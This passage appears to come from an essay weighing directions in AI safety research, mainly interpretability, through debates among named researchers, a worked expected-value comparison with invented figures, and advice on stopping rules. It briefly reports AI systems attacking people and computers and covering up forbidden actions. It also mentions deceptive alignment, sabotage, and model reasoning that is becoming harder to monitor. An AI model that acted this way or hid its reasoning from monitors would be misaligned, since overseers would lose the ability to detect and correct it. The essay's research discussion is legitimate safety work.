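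Ngo made his claim more precise later in the discussion. He said that some safety work would mainly help to persuade politicians and company leaders, and some is engineering that makes models more aligned. He wants more science that could explain something fundamental about intelligence, partly because people would know in advance that a solution based on it worked. He accepts that engineering might reduce risk, but thinks it would do so only with luck and can easily do harm. His argument is strongest if Yudkowsky is right about the first critical try, because nobody could then find out by experiment whether a safeguard they didn't understand would hold.

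Rohin Shah answered that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from partial gains, so anyone who thinks such gains could be enough should generally favour them. He listed several kinds of work that might prevent a catastrophe, including AI control, which tries to get useful work safely from models that may be misaligned, and monitoring models' written reasoning. He conceded that people might not know beforehand that they had succeeded.

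Shah also argued that if the outcome is still open and depends on many things, there should be many ways to improve it a little. He thought partial gains would be nearly useless only in unusual circumstances, for example if the world were already almost certain to be safe or almost certain to be doomed and nobody knew which. He therefore found it odd that Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50% and still thinks so little of engineering.

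Shah gave no historical example, but commercial aviation would be a good one. Flying became very safe through decades of accident investigations and small changes to equipment, training and procedures. But the investigators learned from crashes, and learning from failures may not be possible with a core alignment problem.

Newton and Darwin are a biased sample of curious scientists, because people remember the ones who succeeded. Newton also spent years on alchemy, which produced little. Their work proves that a breakthrough is possible without a theory of change, but a funder can't use it to estimate how often research without one succeeds.

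Nanda's team is less opposed to undirected work than its critics sometimes suggest. It thinks the most important insights might well come from such work, wants some fraction of the field to pursue it, and disagrees internally about how much. Its argument is about which project the next researcher should choose. The team expects the field to have too much curiosity-driven science already, because many researchers find that kind the most appealing. A critic replies in *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) that people must commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. A theory that correctly predicts a surprising measurement does both, so the choice is too stark, but the critic is right to warn about metrics that researchers can improve without understanding anything.

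### Anthropic's change of priorities

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of a "tantalizing possibility" that people could understand the inner workings of AI systems before models became overwhelmingly powerful. That understanding was the long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team.

On 3 December 2026 the team announced that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. Lindsey explains that it now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying models' thinking at different levels of abstraction, so it has not abandoned basic science. He gives several reasons:

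- **Reading what models write is becoming less reliable.** More of a model's thinking may take place without appearing in its output. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic has a similar concern about Claude Mythos 5.2.
- **There are real incidents to investigate.** AI systems have attacked real people and computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and to explain the cause in terms the public can follow.
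- **Developers want to anticipate the effects of training.** They need to know how a change in training will shape a model's alignment before they make it.

These are good reasons for a team with access to frontier models and the records of their misconduct, but they apply less to a university group that has neither. The announcement also isn't strong evidence that long-term work will fail. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but the team changed focus partly because urgent problems had appeared that it was well placed to work on.

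In 2025 Nanda's team at DeepMind recommended practical work partly because others neglected it, and looked forward to a time when they no longer did. Anthropic's team has since made a similar shift toward practical work, which weakens that argument. An additional researcher may now contribute more by taking up the long-term work that both teams have scaled back.

The recent return to single neurons is another reason to keep some of that work going. Researchers had given up on neurons because they responded to unrelated things, representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers usually have to alter many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so people can still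 read the fact from them.

The field may still have been right to move away from neurons when it did. Cammarata attributes part of the improvement to newer architectures, and some of the recent work relied on AI agents that didn't exist then. But an abandoned method can become promising again when circumstances change, and someone has to remember it well enough to notice. A funder can cheaply make this more likely by paying one or two people to retry an abandoned method every year or so.

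### A comparison with invented figures

In this invented example, undetected deceptive alignment creates a 20% risk of catastrophe. A long-shot method needs eight years and has a 5% chance of working. If it works, it would cut the risk by 16 percentage points, to 4%. A modest method needs one year and has a 60% chance of working, but would cut the risk by only one point, to 19%.

The expected reduction in risk from adding one team is

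v · p · (1 − p)ⁿ · t

where v is the reduction if the method works, p is the chance that a team succeeds given enough time, n is the number of other teams already trying, and t is the chance that there is enough time. The factor (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all the other teams fail, since a second success at the same thing adds nothing. It assumes that the teams are equally good and that their chances are independent.

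| Situation | Long shot | Modest method |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of time, no other teams | 0.80 points | 0.60 points |
| 30% chance of having eight years, 95% chance of having one | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| The same, with two other teams on each method | 0.22 | 0.09 |

The long shot is the better choice when there is plenty of time. When time is likely to be short, the method that offers a modest gain is better, unless two other teams are working on each method. In that case the long shot is again the better choice, because one of those teams will probably achieve the modest gain anyway.

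The best choice also depends on how many teams a funder can support. Under the short timetable in the second row, a funder with one team should give it the modest method. A funder with ten teams should put two on the modest method and eight on the long shot. This split gives an expected reduction of about 2.4 points, compared with 1.9 if all ten pursue the long shot and 0.95 if all ten pursue the modest method. This holds only if the eight teams try independent ideas.

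But there may be ten different modest gains available, each as large as the first and adding to the others. Ten teams could then reduce the risk by 5.7 points, and the funder should ignore the long shot. Shah and Ngo disagree about something close to this. Shah expects partial gains to be plentiful and to help substantially together, while Ngo is more inclined to believe that even many people pursuing them won't reliably improve things. A judge can examine this for particular methods by checking whether they fail on the same models.

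It is hard to say how crowded any approach is. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on taking networks apart to understand them. That number can't simply replace n in the formula, because many of these researchers share methods and assumptions. Nanda's team also finds it hard to tell whether the ambitious version of this work is overcrowded.

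The 5% is the least reliable number. If the true chance were 1%, the modest method would be the better choice in all three rows, and nobody can tell a 1% idea from a 5% idea by reading a proposal. Proposers also have an incentive to choose the higher figure. A funder will therefore often gain more from a cheap experiment that narrows the range than from a more careful calculation.

Dangerous systems that arrive soon will probably resemble today's language models, so Nanda's team expects practical work on current models to carry over. Much of that work may be obsolete if the systems arrive late and look very different. Basic science might last longer, but the team points out that a lot of existing interpretability research doesn't transfer well either. The team suggests favouring questions that have stayed relevant across several architectures, such as how networks represent more concepts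 than they have neurons.

### When AI systems do the research

AI agents already do some interpretability research. Tigges and colleagues used them to describe neurons, and Zhong and colleagues used them to tune a method. Nanda's team wants researchers to learn to use such agents now, so that interpretability can keep up if AI systems also speed up the development of more capable models.

Suppose AI makes both methods in the invented example four times faster, so the long shot takes two years and the modest method three months. If the chance of having enough time is now 80% for the long shot and 99% for the modest method, and there are no other teams, the long shot is worth 0.64 points and the modest method 0.59. Automation has put the long shot slightly ahead. But if the same AI systems also make dangerous models arrive four times sooner, the chances return to 30% and 95%, and the modest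 method is worth much more than the long shot.

AI may also speed up some research much more than other research. An agent can make fast progress when it can use a score to check whether each attempt was better than the last. Many modest projects have such a score, whereas a long-term project may depend on somebody noticing that the field is asking the wrong question. If agents could cheaply do most of the work that can be scored, people should spend more time on the rest. This advice would be wrong if AI systems soon became better than people at choosing questions too, because researchers might then spend five years on something an AI could do in a month.

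One way to prepare is to favour methods that improve with more data and computing power. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) takes this approach in replying to Nanda and to Leo Gao, who defended the aim of full understanding. It argues that each side is right about something important but also misses something. It presents a tool that researchers train as a whole, instead of assembling an explanation piece by piece. Such a tool could benefit from automation without much extra human labour, but it could also scale up a mistake in its training objective.

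Someone must also check what the automated researchers produce. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, warns that models' written explanations, including their step-by-step reasoning, do not reliably show what happens inside the models, and calls for deeper checks on the mechanisms. An agent that writes 100,000 neuron descriptions has made little progress if people can verify only 100 and don't know whether the rest are as good.

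This gives some modest methods a value that the example leaves out. If Jan Leike is right that people mainly need to align a model that can do alignment research, a tool that detects sabotage or careless errors by that model could help every later project. If success with the modest method would raise the long shot's chance from 5% to 6%, then with plenty of time that adds 0.6 × 0.01 × 16, or about 0.1 points, to the modest method's value. A judge should ask what else a method would make possible, especially when its direct benefit is small.

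### Time limits and results that end a project

Nanda's team defends its two-week limit on exploration as a deadline for deciding whether to continue. Researchers who still have ideas or see signs of progress may continue, but they should do so deliberately, not by default. They can also try a new approach to the same hard problem. If an extension produces no result that helps on any objective task, the team advises against another. It allows longer periods for research with slow feedback, such as designing new architectures. It also recommends discussing the decision to continue or stop with someone outside the project.

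Nanda's team also describes a looser approach that has worked well for Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which tends to follow its curiosity until it understands a behaviour and uses an objective task mainly as a final check. Nanda's team considers Lindsey's team unusually successful at this but doesn't expect most researchers to do as well without firmer limits.

A short limit could kill a good idea early, which is what Ngo fears. The invented long shot shows how much that would matter. It takes eight years for a 5% chance of success, or about 0.6% per year of work. Now suppose the first six months end in an experiment that only 20% of such projects would pass, and that every project capable of succeeding is among them. Stopping the others cuts the average cost to

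0.5 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 2 years

for the same 5% chance, or 2.5% per year.

Even a bad experiment can help. If it wrongly stopped half of the projects that would have succeeded, the chance of success would fall to 2.5%, but the average time spent on a project would be about 1.8 years. That is still about a 1.4% chance of success per year of work, more than twice the original rate. The funder would do better by stopping projects and starting others, provided it had similarly promising ones to start. If the field had only one serious idea, the funder should be much more reluctant to stop work on it.

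Before starting a project, researchers should agree on what result would end it, because they will be able to explain away almost any disappointment later. For a tool meant to find the causes of misbehaviour, they might write: "After six months, we will give 20 natural faults to investigators with and without the tool. If those with the tool don't find at least three more causes than those without it, we will stop." They should choose faults that the tool's inventors haven't seen, and give the investigators without the tool the best simple methods. Luck could decide a close result with so few faults, so they should also agree beforehand which results would lead them to repeat the test.

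For basic science, the agreed result can be a prediction. Newton couldn't have forecast the uses of mechanics, but people could check his theory against the motions of the planets long before anyone used it to launch a satellite. A researcher who can't say how a theory of neural networks will reduce risk may still be able to use it to make predictions about a network nobody has examined. It is much fairer to judge curiosity-driven work by its predictions than to demand a theory of change.

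Impressive demonstrations deserve less weight than they usually get. If a method works on 5% of prompts and its inventors try 50, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one good example to publish. A judge should ask how many cases they tried and who chose them. Some less striking results are better early signs:

- The method's advantage over simple alternatives grows as models become more capable.
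- Outsiders get it to work without help from its inventors.
- Each new model takes less expert time than the last.

None of these proves that a method will solve a core problem, but a project that still has none of them after two years is a good candidate for stopping, even if its best example looks good.

### Understanding that also speeds up capabilities

A method that explains how a model works may help developers build a more capable one. Soares, who supports interpretability research, argued in 2023 that if the field succeeds well enough to matter, it will probably find serious improvements to capabilities before it makes AI safe. He thought the field wasn't close to finding them and that secrecy would slow its growth, but he wanted researchers to be ready to share such results only with people committed to not using them to advance capabilities. He considered it more urgent to stop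 publishing research that directly advances capabilities. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie shared the concern about interpretability in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*.

There is evidence that this has already happened on a small scale. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) defends the field against the charge that it has produced no major innovations. In 2013, he writes, researchers used a method for explaining image classifiers to find a classifier that set a new record. Later, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer architecture. Potts counts these as successes, but someone who wants more time before dangerous systems arrive would consider at least some of them harmful.

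Goodfire's *intentional design* goes further and presents interpretability as a chance to "completely reimagine the way we build AI". The company hopes to steer what models learn during training and says it plans to do so responsibly. Better control over training could make models both safer and more capable, and a company that sells the technology has a commercial reason to pursue both.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, describes a less direct downside in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a problem legible if company leaders and governments can see it and are unlikely to allow deployment until somebody solves it. Solving a legible problem removes their reason to wait, so deployment comes sooner and leaves less time for problems they don't see. On this view, a tool that eliminated obvious misconduct could do harm if deceptive alignment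 remained. But making a hidden problem visible would be almost as good as solving it, so work that mainly produces convincing evidence, which Ngo rates low, would be among the most valuable.

Commenters doubted that leaders would wait for obvious problems to be solved before deploying AI systems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders deploy systems despite such problems, solving them prevents real harm and hardly speeds up deployment. Another commenter argued that fear of advancing capabilities has kept researchers away from concrete new ideas about alignment, and that the missed progress outweighs the benefit of slowing AI. A third suspected the opposite but admitted that the question would be hard to study without bias.

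Wei Dai also objected that curiosity drove much of the progress in AI that now worries both him and Ngo. Ngo replied that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that the field set this aside when it began to scale up deep learning and pursue measurable results. He regards interpretability as one of only about two areas of AI safety that seem robustly good. Ngo's account of this history is plausible, but it doesn't answer Potts's examples, in which understanding a network helped people build better ones.

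Most current methods probably do little harm by speeding up capabilities, since far more people work on capabilities directly and developers have many other ways to improve a model. A rare result that explains why training works so well could do much more harm. In the invented example, suppose such a result cut the chance of having eight years from 30% to 25%. The long shot would lose a sixth of its value, and so would every other safety project that needed eight years. The long shot's inventors would have little reason to count the loss to those other projects, so a funder should ask about that loss before they publish.
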